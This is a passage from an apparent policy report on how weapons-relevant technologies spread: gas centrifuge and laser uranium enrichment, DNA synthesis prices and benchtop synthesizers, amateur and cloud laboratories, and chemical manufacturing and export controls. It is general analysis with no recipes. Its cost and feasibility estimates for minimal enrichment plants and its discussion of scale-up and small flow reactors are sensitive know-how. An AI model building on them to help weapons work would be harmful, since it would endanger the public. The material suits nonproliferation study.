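The number of successful countries depends on the definition of success. Jenkins describes the twenty as states that have "built enrichment facilities", but Laughter's survey lists only about ten countries with a centrifuge plant in operation in 2007, even counting pilot plants. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which are not on that list. His programmes are mostly efforts to develop a working machine, and a country can do that without going on to run a plant.

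Kemp's average of two years for simple indigenous programmes, compared with six for Pakistan, covers only the time taken to develop the centrifuge. He thinks that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would have fitted into a high-school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

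Acton's estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars is more than ten times Kemp's. Acton meant the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale, whether at home or with stolen designs, while Kemp meant the cost of a minimal plant using the most basic machine. Development, failed prototypes and the ordinary waste of a secret government project would add to Kemp's figure. Even so, for a state that wants only a few weapons, the relevant cost is closer to Kemp's figure, which would be within reach of many poor governments.

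Kemp also concluded that today's controls would not have stopped the programmes in his sample. His test is better than counting programmes because it compares what the builders used with what exporters now restrict. But it leaves out much of what a programme would face now, such as foreign agents sabotaging its equipment and following its purchases. Iran had to cope with both, but Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges without facing either.

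### Did the network help its customers?

Montgomery's argument rests on two claims, that Khan's network slowed its customers and that it exposed them. The evidence from the four countries supports these claims to different degrees.

Slowing is easiest to see in Iran, which spent twelve years on its first machine, while simple indigenous ones took an average of two. Iran had drawings, thousands of parts and, by some accounts, training from its suppliers, but in Khan's words it lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Even this case is uncertain. Burr notes that experts dispute whether the transfers gave Iran a meaningful head start, and a government with those weaknesses might have taken just as long without them.

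Pakistan's case is harder to judge. Switching to Khan's plans meant changing its whole enrichment programme, and Montgomery uses Kemp's figures of two and six years to measure the delay. But the two-year average for developing the simple machine comes from a group that includes rich industrial countries. If Pakistan would have needed four years, the theft delayed it by two years and gave it a better centrifuge. Nobody knows how long it would have taken, because Pakistan stopped the simpler work before it produced a result.

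Libya had already failed to build a centrifuge in the 1980s with a European expert's help, and it failed again with Khan's, so his network cannot have slowed it by much. North Korea, also supplied by Khan, chose a better design, used its own parts and ended up with a working industry. The buyer's own competence seems to explain most of the difference.

The evidence that the network exposed its customers is also mixed. It is strongest for Libya. American and British agencies knew of the shipments by 2000, and Libya gave up its programme soon after they stopped the 2003 cargo. But Iran's programme stayed largely secret for 17 years, and an opposition group revealed the site at Natanz. Montgomery says that knowledge of the shared designs later helped in sabotaging Iran's plant, including with Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged centrifuges. North Korea's tube orders gave a clear warning,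 and he thinks it could have constrained the programme if governments had handled it better. In Pakistan's case, other governments knew a good deal and chose not to press.

So exposure helped only where a government was willing and able to act on it. Two of the four countries now have weapons programmes that use enriched uranium, and a third came close enough for other states to bomb it, which makes the outcome hard to call a success. Montgomery can answer that it would have been worse without the network, but only if Kemp is right that the technical barrier was already low and such countries could have built a simple centrifuge quickly by themselves. If Kemp is wrong, Khan gave them something they would otherwise have lacked, and his network did more harm than Montgomery allows.

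### What the histories leave open

All of these comparisons are limited to programmes that came to light. Kemp's list would miss a secret programme that succeeded and stayed hidden, which would make the centrifuge look harder to build than it is. Iran's 17 years of near-secrecy suggest that this is a real possibility. The list would also miss a small effort that failed after a year and left no records. Such early failures are by far the easiest programmes to forget, and leaving them out makes the centrifuge look easier to build than it is.

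Independence in centrifuge development is a matter of degree. The American team of 15 worked from a design that Zippe had brought out of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet group included German scientists whom the army had brought there. Zippe then took the ideas to West Germany too. A country that started in the 1970s could read work published before the secrecy agreement. Its programme may have had no foreign supplier and still have relied heavily on foreign work. The people who ran such a programme also have a motive to play down that foreign help, and Kemp's interviews had to rely partly on their word.

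A working centrifuge is also only one step toward a weapon. The builder still has to run a cascade steadily, supply it with uranium in the right form and make the weapon itself. The averages in Kemp's study describe centrifuge development, which used to be the hardest step, and are little help in estimating how long the other steps take or how often they go wrong.

Researchers also cannot isolate the effect of controls from these histories. The governments that faced the tightest restrictions were usually poor, badly run or at odds with the countries that made the equipment, and any of these problems could have slowed them. The countries that finished quickly were mostly allies of the United States, and few were racing to build a bomb. A fair comparison would need two similar countries, one under strict controls and the other not, and no such pair exists.

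### Laser enrichment

Lasers can also separate uranium isotopes, because a tuned laser affects one isotope more than the other. The early history of this method resembles that of the centrifuge. The United States spent heavily on its own laser process and gave up, while Silex Systems, a small Australian firm, kept developing another. The company that had dropped the American programme was a partner of Silex, but in 2003 it judged the Silex process too expensive and chose the centrifuge. General Electric acquired the rights to the process in 2006 and later worked with Hitachi.

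General Electric claimed that a laser enrichment plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. These claims resembled Kemp's description of the centrifuge. Acton pointed out that inspectors might therefore find a secret laser plant even harder to detect. He could not say whether the process was suitable for making bomb material, because that depended partly on classified information.

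The American government never fully assessed the proliferation risk. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in 2012, it considered only the company's handling of secrets and left other proliferation questions to other departments, which ignored them. The company was the only body with detailed knowledge of the process that had studied the risk, and its assessment reportedly ran to seven pages, three of them the authors' biographies. By contrast, officials in 1960 had read several studies of the centrifuge and briefed Congress within months of Zippe's results.

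In other ways governments were better placed to control laser enrichment. They classified the Silex process before it was commercially proven, and the United States and Australia signed a treaty to govern its transfer. Centrifuge work was classified only after the simple design was out. Acton distinguishes three strategies a country can follow with a sensitive technology: develop it and refuse to share, develop it and sell it under conditions, or give it up and urge others to do the same. In the 1960 agreement, countries that had already lost part of the secret attempted the first strategy. The Silex treaty came at an earlier stage of the technology's development, but if the United States had refused a licence, the Australian company might have taken the process elsewhere, much as German and Dutch centrifuge research would have continued whatever Washington classified.

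More importantly, the centrifuge spread because a small team could build a simple version with ordinary tools, and nobody has shown that the same is true of laser enrichment. The failure of the American programme suggests that it may not be. Several years after getting its licence, General Electric and Hitachi's company had not decided whether to build a plant. It later withdrew, and Silex and the Canadian uranium company Cameco took over the project. In 2025 their joint company applied for a licence for a plant in Kentucky.

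A profitable plant there would settle one of Acton's questions by showing other countries that the method can make money. Whether they could copy it is a separate question, which the Oak Ridge team answered for the centrifuge in 15 months. No comparable public demonstration exists for lasers. Until one does, the centrifuge's history is a reason to watch laser enrichment closely but a poor basis for predicting how fast it will spread.

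## Falling prices and wider supply in laboratory biotechnology

The spread of laboratory biotechnology is easier to trace than that of gas centrifuges, because laboratories buy most of what they use from commercial suppliers. Centrifuges have no published prices, so historians of their spread depend on interviews and declassified files. The most useful prices in biotechnology are those for reading DNA, or sequencing, and writing it, or synthesis. Sequencing finds the order of the chemical units, called bases, in an existing sample.

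DNA synthesis matters more for controls than sequencing does. Synthesis screening works only while people have to buy synthetic DNA from a supplier, so the price of that DNA and the number of sellers affect how long screening will remain effective. Cheap sequencing adds to the stock of published sequences, which nobody can withdraw.

### Carlson's price curves

Robert Carlson, then a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, began collecting these prices in the summer of 2000. The data were scarce, so he telephoned laboratories for estimates and searched technical notes. He published the results in a 2003 paper. Carlson (2022) recalls in *DNA Synthesis Cost Data* that a reviewer of that paper was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". His graphs later became known as Carlson curves. He took years to get comfortable with the name,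 because the curves are "just data rather than a law of the universe".

The table gives some of his figures in US dollars per base. Short strands are single-stranded pieces that laboratories use in everyday tests and that suppliers join to make genes, which are typically a thousand or more bases long.

| Year | Reading | Writing short strands | Writing genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.00 | 0.75 | no figure |
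| 2000 | 0.25 | 0.30 | no figure |
| 2003 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.00075 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | omitted | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | omitted | 0.05 | 0.02 |

By these figures, a gene of 1,000 bases cost about $4,000 in 2003 and $150 in 2014. Reading and writing short strands cost about the same in 2000, but by 2009 reading was thousands of times cheaper than writing.

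The table leaves out the later reading prices because Carlson's entries fall a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, which probably reflects a change of source or an error. He stopped tracking reading prices and recommends the series from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2025) reproduces that series for 2001 to 2022, without adjusting for inflation.

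The gene price for 2017 is lower than the price of the short strands that go into a gene. The likely reason, according to Carlson's 2025 update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, is that suppliers can now build genes from strands made in tiny volumes on chips, where they used to need strands made in fairly large volumes. People in the industry say the chip-made strands cost between a thousandth and a tenth of a cent per base, though Carlson finds the data hard to pin down.

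The Centre for Future Generations, a European policy institute, reports the same gap between falls in the cost of reading and writing DNA over a longer period. Its *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, updated in August 2026, puts the cost of reading a whole human genome at about €1 million in 2007, €100,000 in 2010 and as little as €100 to €200 today, at least a 5,000-fold fall. The price of writing DNA has fallen only 33- to 100-fold since the 1990s, from about €10 a base to between €0.10 and €0.30. These figures are rounded, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

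### Why writing stayed expensive

Part of the reason is technical. The sequencing machines that arrived in the mid-2000s read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and they can correct a mistake by reading the same stretch again. Laboratories commonly read a human genome about 30 times. In DNA synthesis, however, a mistake makes the strand itself faulty.

Chemical synthesis adds one base at a time, so mistakes build up with length. If each addition succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of 200-base strands will be perfect, but only 22 per cent of 300-base strands. The Centre for Future Generations puts the commercial ceiling for a single chemically made strand at about 300 bases, although researchers reported one of 1,728 bases in 2025. Suppliers of longer DNA have to join many short strands and check the result, which takes labour as well as chemicals.

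Carlson puts more weight on the business reason. People often compare his curves with Moore's Law, the long trend towards more transistors on each computer chip. A better chip needs more transistors, so demand for them keeps growing. But a company that wants to make a drug in engineered cells needs synthetic DNA only while it is testing designs. The cells copy the final version as they multiply, so the company may never order it again.

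Falling prices kept the market for synthetic DNA small. Carlson's 2016 post *On DNA and Transistors* cites market research that valued worldwide sales in 2014 at $241 million for short strands and $137 million for genes. In 2022 he estimated that the industry's total revenue had hardly grown in ten years, because prices had fallen about as fast as orders had risen. Most of the companies that once sold synthesis as a service had disappeared, some after charging less than the DNA cost them to make. Others still sell at a loss to attract customers for other services or to keep a large plant running for their own projects.

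These conditions help explain why gene prices flattened. The company that claimed the largest share of the gene market in 2014 reported an average price of 34 cents per base pair, which is one base on each of the two matching strands that DNA normally has. Carlson thought this too high and suggested that counting the bases on both strands would bring it down to a more reasonable 17 cents per base. The Centre for Future Generations' price range for 2026 is similar, so an ordinary customer may have paid about the same in both years.

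Made-to-order DNA can improve even when its price stays flat. *Engineering Biology*, a research roadmap from EBRC, describes a mature market in which suppliers compete on accuracy, speed, confidentiality and customer service as well as price. The available lengths have also increased. In January 2026 a large supplier announced that it would start selling another company's made-to-order DNA in lengths of up to 50,000 base pairs, according to the University of Iowa Research Park (2026). In 2014, a buyer would normally have had to assemble a piece that long.

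In gene synthesis, low prices drove suppliers out of business, and a control is easier to run when there are fewer sellers. This complicates the erosion argument, which combines falling costs and a growing number of suppliers into one premise. Carlson also expects prices to rise occasionally, either because suppliers can no longer afford their losses or because competition weakens.

### The seven-cent price of 2026

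Elegen, a private California company, cut its lowest advertised price for DNA by about two-thirds in seventeen months. Its fact sheet, *Ordering ENFINIA DNA*, gave a starting price of 20 cents per base pair in August 2024, and by March 2025 the company was advertising 15 cents. In January 2026 it announced that it would sell DNA for "as low as $0.07 per base pair". Its product page, *ENFINIA Linear DNA to 7kb for just $0.07/bp*, describes this as a 50 per cent cut.

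This is one vendor's price for its cheapest product, linear pieces of up to 7,000 base pairs. Two other products in the same announcement start at 11 and 12 cents. In 2024 the company said that its price could rise with the length and complexity of the order. It attributes the cut to a new automated production system. Outsiders cannot tell whether seven cents covers the company's costs, and Carlson's account of the industry gives reason to question whether it does.

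Advertised DNA prices are hard to compare over time. Gen9, a company that stopped operating independently in 2017, once advertised gene-length DNA at "as low as 3 cents per base pair", but that offer was for industrial customers ordering millions of base pairs. Elegen describes its price as an ordinary list price. Plotting the two together would make DNA appear to have become more expensive, and a halving time calculated from such prices would mostly reflect differences between products. Elegen's price is better evidence that small buyers can now get prices once available only to bulk buyers. If other suppliers match it, the long period of flat prices is probably over.

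### More sellers and cheaper laboratories

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (Institute for Progress, 2026). A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States, 11 per cent in the European Union, and the remaining 60 or so in other countries.

The institute nevertheless describes the supply as concentrated, because gene-length DNA is hard to make accurately and three jurisdictions contain about 70 per cent of the companies. The number of companies is also a poor guide to how much DNA each one supplies. In 2014 the company reporting 34 cents per base pair claimed more than a quarter of worldwide gene revenue, so a few large firms may matter much more than the rest. But a buyer refused by one supplier needs only to find another that is willing, whatever its size, so the number of companies matters more than their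 market shares in that case.

Equipment and services have spread as well. Companies sell kits with the materials and instructions for a standard technique, so a laboratory no longer has to prepare everything itself. Contract laboratories will carry out a technique for a fee. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes home laboratories that amateurs put together from household tools and second-hand equipment bought online.

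Most amateurs work in community laboratories, where members share equipment. *DIY-Bio* (Keulartz and van den Belt, 2016) reports that the movement's main website listed 35 local groups in the United States and Canada, 26 in Europe and 11 elsewhere. Jefferson and her colleagues put the website's membership at over 2,000 but note that far fewer people regularly did experiments. Members include both trained scientists and beginners. In a survey of the community used in *Extra-institutional science* (2025), many participants preferred publishing their methods openly to patenting them. This openness helps other amateurs learn and makes it harder to hide a weapons project in a community laboratory.

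Cloud laboratories, the newest kind of service, use automated equipment to run experiments that customers specify over the internet. Public evidence about them is thin, but the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (2026) describes one large trial. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds of experiments. The cost of the ingredients for a gram of a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Two large companies backed the trial, and its goal was harmless and easy to measure, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary customer could get from a cloud laboratory.

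### How fast techniques reach non-specialists

Jackson, Sumner and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this wider spread in *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology*. They worked for the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They chose 22 widely used laboratory techniques, invented between 1937 and 2012, and searched public records for the dates when other laboratories repeated each one, when companies sold kits or services for it, and when universities taught it. They also judged when each technique had become easy and cheap enough for people with little money and "low" skill, meaning no more than secondary school biology.

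Other scientists repeated more than three-quarters of the techniques within a year of first publication. The median technique took 12 to 13 years to reach people with low skill or little money, about half as long to reach the middle level, and 16 years to become available from companies for a fee. Newer techniques generally spread faster. Jackson and colleagues fitted a curve to this trend and predicted that a technique invented in 2020 would reach people with few resources in less than four and a half years, and one invented in 2030 in less than three and a half.

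The medians are better evidence than the predictions. The data include only techniques that have already become easy, so a technique from 2010 that will take 25 years is missing, while one from 1970 that took as long is included. The recent inventions in the data are therefore all quick ones, which would make the spread seem to speed up even if nothing had changed. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it minor, since the trend holds across the whole period. That is a fair defence of the trend among older techniques, but the forecasts extend the curve from its newest end, where the bias is worst.

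If the researchers missed an early kit or course, they recorded a date that was too late, which made the spread look slower than it was. They also judged the skill requirements themselves, without watching beginners try the techniques. Because they picked techniques that had become popular, their list leaves out any that stayed difficult and were abandoned.

In *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (2021), Koen Beumer, an innovation researcher at Utrecht University, argued that "democratization" should mean giving the public a say in how a technology develops. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had used it to mean only that techniques become available to people with limited resources and training. In Montgomery's terms, their study therefore measures diffusion, not adoption.

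### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. If these machines became good and cheap, customers would no longer have to send every order to a supplier who could check it. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), by Carter, Yassif and Isaac of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists.

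At that time the machines could reliably make single strands of up to about 200 bases, long enough for routine laboratory tests but much shorter than most genes. No machine on sale both made short strands and joined them into longer pieces. One machine could join short strands, but users had to order them from its manufacturer. The study lists six companies that were selling or developing benchtop machines, two of them with designs from the 1990s.

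The specialists thought it very likely that machines would make double-stranded pieces of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs within two to five years, that is, by 2028. They thought 10,000 might be possible within five to ten years. Most viruses have genomes longer than that, and bacterial genomes run to more than a million base pairs.

Professional forecasters were slightly less optimistic about the machines a year and a half later. For the Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), they estimated when certain machines would become available and how many would sell. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of their predictions.

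| Question | Middle forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| When a machine that makes 5,000 base pairs becomes available | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| When a machine that makes 10,000 base pairs becomes available | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Price in 2030 of the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| Worldwide sales of machines that make 5,000 base pairs | 54 | 11 to 172 |

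The forecast is for sales of fifty-four machines, far too few to replace the commercial suppliers, though a single machine would still matter if someone who meant harm obtained it.

By 2026 DNA synthesizers had spread further without becoming much more capable. DNA Script, a French company whose synthesizer was the first on the market to use enzymes instead of the older, more hazardous chemistry, signed distributors that year for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* reports a similar agreement for India. The company aims the machine at researchers who are far from the main suppliers and wait a long time for deliveries, but it still makes only short single strands. The Centre for Future Generations describes modern machines that make, join and check DNA in one box. A few companies sell or have announced such machines, but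 most laboratories could not yet buy one. The centre says that three manufacturers account for nearly all the growth in the market.

Accuracy is one of the main limits. Mistakes in the short strands carry over into anything built from them, so someone has to check the longer pieces, and Carter and colleagues found that this checking is hard to automate. The longest pieces also require trained people using methods that the machines cannot perform. Some of the specialists expected these obstacles to disappear within about ten years, but most did not.

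Cost also limits how many laboratories buy machines to make their own DNA. In 2024 the Institute for Progress listed DNA Script's machine at $292,000, and the Centre for Future Generations now gives a figure of about $200,000. At seven cents per base pair, $200,000 would buy almost 2.9 million base pairs from a supplier, or about 2,900 genes of 1,000 base pairs each. Few laboratories need that many, and the owner of a machine must also keep buying materials for it. Suppliers can also adopt the same technical improvements as the machine makers. Cheaper mail-order DNA therefore helps to keep customers with suppliers who can check their orders. The machines still offer speed and confidentiality, and the confidentiality worries biosecurity specialists.

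### Cheap materials and the ability to use them

Price comparisons over time often blur the difference between the price of a material and the cost of the knowledge, labour and failed attempts that come before a working result. The Institute for Progress notes that making the poliovirus genome from scratch cost $300,000 in 2002, while the DNA would now cost less than $1,000. These figures are probably not like for like, because the DNA alone would have cost roughly a tenth of $300,000 at Carlson's 2003 price for genes. The earlier figure therefore seems to include a good deal of research work. The price of the DNA has collapsed, but the cost of the expert work may have fallen much less.

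In 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta reported that they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct, from commercially made DNA. Their success shows what an expert laboratory could do by then, but it is little evidence of what beginners could do, because the team had long experience with that family of viruses. Carter and colleagues similarly argue that someone using a benchtop DNA synthesis machine to try to make a dangerous organism would still face serious technical obstacles after obtaining the DNA.

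Carlson reaches a similar view from the commercial side. In IEEE Spectrum's *DNA Manufacturing Enters the Age of Mass Production*, he says that making and testing more DNA is "not the hard part" of developing a product, and that moving from the test tube to commercial scale accounts for 90 per cent of the cost. That percentage doesn't apply to a weapons programme, which would not need commercial efficiency. Still, his remark is a reason not to treat a fall in the price of DNA as an equal fall in the cost of a whole project.

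Amateur biologists have cheap equipment and plenty of enthusiasm, but some have struggled with basic laboratory skills. Jefferson and colleagues report that a London group made mistakes in measuring and transferring small amounts of liquid, and that a Manchester group had similar trouble with a standard method of copying DNA. Biology students learn these skills by repetition under supervision. Both cases are more than a decade old, and kits have improved since.

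Low prices can help people acquire skill. When a gene cost $4,000, only a well-funded laboratory could afford many failed experiments. At $70, a beginner can fail repeatedly and learn from it. The effect is probably largest for people who have some training but little money, such as graduate students at poor universities, and smallest for people who cannot tell why an experiment failed.

A buyer can also pay others to do the difficult steps. Jackson and colleagues found that the time before companies offer a new technique as a service is shrinking faster than the time before the technique becomes easy or cheap. A contract laboratory can therefore make up for some missing skills, but its staff see what the customer has asked for, and a programme that depends on several such companies gives each of them a chance to notice it.

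## The spread of chemical manufacturing and process know-how

Thousands of plants around the world make ordinary industrial chemicals, compared with about 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA. Supply-side controls have therefore always been poorly suited to chemical weapons. Since the 1990s, much of the chemical industry's growth has been in China, which does not belong to the Australia Group.

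### Where the industry grew

Fine chemicals are complex products, such as drug ingredients, that factories make in fairly small amounts. They have no public price series like Carlson's for DNA. The best long-run figures cover sales of all chemicals together and come from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. Its *Facts & Figures 2023* (2023) shows that world sales rose from €1,352 billion in 2002 to €5,434 billion in 2022, and that Europe fell from first to second place among producing regions.

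| Year | EU share of world sales | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 28% | no figure |
| 2009 | 21% | 24% |
| 2012 | 17.8% | no figure, but already the largest producer |
| 2024 | 13% | 46% |

Cefic gives the figures for 2009 and 2024. The other two come from trade journal articles that drew on its reports, European Rubber Journal's *Cefic warns of ‘competitive disadvantage’ as EU chemical market share declines* and CHEManager's *The EU Chemical Industry in a Global Context* (2014). The shares are in current prices, so exchange rates affect them, and the 2012 figure probably still includes Britain, but neither could account for a change this large.

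The EU chemical industry's sales rose from a little under €400 billion in 2003 to about €635 billion in 2024. Inflation probably explains most of that increase, so European output may have changed little while production elsewhere multiplied.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has tracked the same shift. At a meeting of the organisation's science advisers, René van Sloten of Cefic described the industry of 1997 as "tripolar", with the EU, Japan and the United States in the lead. By 2017 China had roughly 40 per cent of production, and Brazil, India, South Korea, the Middle East and South East Asia had become important producers. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017) records that the growth in Asia was unforeseen even in the years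 just before it, so governments that draw up export controls had little warning. Some of the newer producers are themselves targets of those controls, including Iran, which BASF's *Trends in the Chemical Industry* (2025) lists as one of the Middle East's two leading chemical producers.

Totals for all chemicals may exaggerate how far fine chemical production has moved, because European companies have responded to competition by concentrating on specialised, high-value products. The number of plants that countries declare to the OPCW is a closer guide. Most are "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists and include many drug, dye and pesticide plants. In India the number rose from 360 to 574 over thirteen counts, according to the country's treaty office, the NACWC. Most of the increase came between the first and fourth counts, so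 it may partly reflect better reporting rather than new factories.

### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

In the 1980s, most of the western governments whose companies supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme did not yet require a licence for such sales. Some sellers faced consequences much later. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted a Dutch trader of complicity in war crimes for selling chemicals to Iraq, which used them to make mustard gas.

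The Australia Group's fifteen founders included the United States, Japan and most members of the European Community, so in 1985 the group covered most of the relevant chemical industry. It kept that position for perhaps fifteen or twenty years. Iraq did much of its buying before the controls were in place, and by the 2000s the industry was growing fastest outside the group. The period in which members both held most of the supply of precursors and restricted it was therefore short.

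The Australia Group has tried to keep up with the spread of chemical production. Its list of precursors has grown from a handful of chemicals to more than sixty, and its controls also cover chemical manufacturing equipment. India, one of the large new producers, joined in 2018, but China, with close to half of world chemical sales, remains outside.

China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and licenses exports of dual-use chemicals under its own laws. But members of the Australia Group tell one another about the sales they refuse, and China is not part of that exchange. Chinese officials may therefore not know that a member has already refused a buyer. This year the group asked all countries to control chloropicrin strictly, acknowledging that its members could not do so alone.

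Some developing countries have long objected to the group itself, arguing that a club of suppliers conflicts with the convention's promise not to hamper peaceful trade in chemicals. Their objection makes it harder for the group to recruit the countries whose membership would matter most.

The size of the civilian market is as much of a problem as the number of sellers. The convention's Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in large quantities. The OPCW (2025) reports that in 2023 countries traded about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The Schedule 3 trade involved 124 countries.

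Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, roughly a quarter of one per cent of a single year's trade in Schedule 3 chemicals alone. This compares only scale, since Syria built up its stock over years and not all of it was of one type. Total trade figures will not expose a weapons programme, because the quantities it needs are too small to stand out in the commercial market. Pakistan's share of the world's centrifuge capacity is similarly tiny. Controls therefore have to identify unusual customers or orders.

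### What is known about later programmes

There is much less evidence on how Syria supplied its programme than on how Iraq did. UN inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq after 1991 and could reconstruct many of its purchases. In Syria, the OPCW spent a decade arguing with the government over what it had declared. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, disclosing a production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised were still unresolved.

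The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 opened the country to inspectors. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information the OPCW has received suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). The OPCW (2026) reported that its staff had visited 20 locations by the spring, and that at least two could be sites Syria should have declared. In January 2026 the new authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents totalling more than 50,000 pages. If these include purchasing records, they may show whether Syria bought from the same kinds of western companies as Iraq or turned to newer suppliers.

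The claim that later programmes benefited from the wider spread of suppliers is plausible but unproven. One court case is some evidence against it. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping chemicals to Syria without the required licences. Belgium was a founding member of the Australia Group, so the controls failed inside the group. The case did not establish that the chemicals went into weapons.

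Syria's case also shows that controls can reveal a problem without being able to fix it. The OPCW (2026) confirmed in May that it had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. The doubts concerned what Syria had not declared. Iraq had also hidden its nuclear programme from the IAEA before 1991 by not declaring it, but in Syria the OPCW knew that the declaration was incomplete. It said so repeatedly but could not force Syria to resolve the problem.

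Some attacks in Syria depended little on the international trade in precursors. OPCW investigators concluded that Islamic State units had probably fired sulfur mustard at the town of Marea in September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 people, at least 11 of whom had symptoms consistent with exposure. Mustard dates from the First World War, but the Islamic State controlled cities at the time of the attack, so the case is weak evidence about what a small group without territory could do.

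Investigators also found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine, an industrial chemical so widely used to treat water that no export control could make it scarce. At the 2017 workshop, Stephanie Dare-Doyen, an OPCW policy officer, said it was an open question how inspections could respond to such use. She suggested that inspectors might look at the toxic chemicals on a site that posed a significant risk of misuse, instead of mainly checking those the country had declared.

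### Process know-how

The reactions used to make the older chemical weapons have been in the open literature for decades. Process know-how, the practical ability to carry out such reactions reliably in large quantities, has four main parts.

Scale-up, the move from a laboratory flask to an industrial vessel, makes reactions harder to cool. A vessel ten times larger in every direction has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the wall area. Heat leaves mostly through the walls, so a reaction that is easy to keep cool in a flask can run out of control in a factory. Some of the chemicals also corrode ordinary steel, which is why the Australia Group controls certain corrosion-resistant equipment. Workers need protection from the lethal products. Purity matters because by-products can make a weapons agent break down in storage. UN inspectors found that much of Iraq's nerve agent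 was impure and deteriorated quickly, although Iraq had money, foreign equipment and years of practice.

Ordinary industry has made several of these problems easier to solve. Computers in many plants now monitor and adjust temperature and pressure, which operators once did by judgement. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that by the early 1990s stricter safety rules were already bringing specialised equipment into ordinary plants. The drug industry has since gone further, because some modern medicines are so potent that workers must not breathe in even traces of them. Skill in containing dangerous substances has spread with this business. In 2024 OPCW members discussed what highly active drug ingredients mean for inspections.

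Companies also buy expertise that they once had to develop themselves. Custom synthesis firms make a chemical to a client's specification, and sometimes work out how to scale up its production. At a workshop of the US National Academies, the industrial chemist Detlef Maennig said that one of the main changes in the industry over twenty years was information technology that spread technical know-how more quickly. He also said that even well-meaning companies struggled to comply fully with the growing body of chemical regulations.

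A drug company gains more from this outsourcing than a secret weapons programme would, because a contractor sees the recipe and has its own reasons to avoid making something illegal. Automation avoids this problem, but a control system only keeps a process within limits that someone already understands. It can't work out why an unfamiliar process is going wrong. That skill is largely tacit, and experiments are still needed to establish whether AI systems could supply it. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) note emerging risks from states and other groups in chemical weapons in their survey of AI and arms control in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*.

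### Small continuous-flow equipment

Traditional fine-chemical plants work in batches. Operators fill a vessel, run the reaction, empty the vessel and start again. In continuous-flow equipment, pumps push the ingredients through narrow channels or tubes, and the product comes out the other end without a break. Only a little reacts at a time, so heat escapes easily and an accident involves less material. Drug companies value this equipment for reactions too hazardous to run in a large tank.

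Arms control specialists have been interested in the same features since the mid-2000s. Better heat control removes part of the scale-up problem, since an operator can run a small unit for longer or add more units instead of designing a bigger vessel. A small plant may also be harder for inspectors to find. If the equipment became common, a control on large corrosion-resistant vessels would be less effective.

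The convention requires a review every five years that takes account of scientific and technological change. *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 technical report from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, contributed to this process. In their reports to the 2008 and 2013 review conferences, the OPCW's science advisers treated small flow reactors as a development to monitor. They discussed new production methods again at the 2017 workshop, where participants observed that companies adopt an innovation only if it is practical and economically viable.

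That observation explains why new equipment spreads through industry more slowly than the research suggests, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because a government that wants nerve agent for its army can ignore commercial viability. Such a government has little need of new equipment, though, since batch methods have worked for a century and engineers everywhere know them. Flow equipment needs careful adjustment for each reaction, doesn't suit every reaction, and doesn't make a toxic product any easier to purify or store. *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, a 2022 Nautilus Institute study by Forman and Kelle, notes that recent chemical attacks have not showcased advanced technology.

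A process that Sean Simpson of LanzaTech described at the workshop could eventually matter more to controls on equipment. It uses bacteria to turn waste gases from steel mills into fuels and chemicals. Participants noted that this moves the complexity of a chemical plant from the hardware to the biology. Export controls on reactors and pumps are less effective when the equipment is the simple part. In 2017 LanzaTech's first commercial plants were still under construction, and 85 to 90 per cent of the chemical industry's raw material came from oil and gas.

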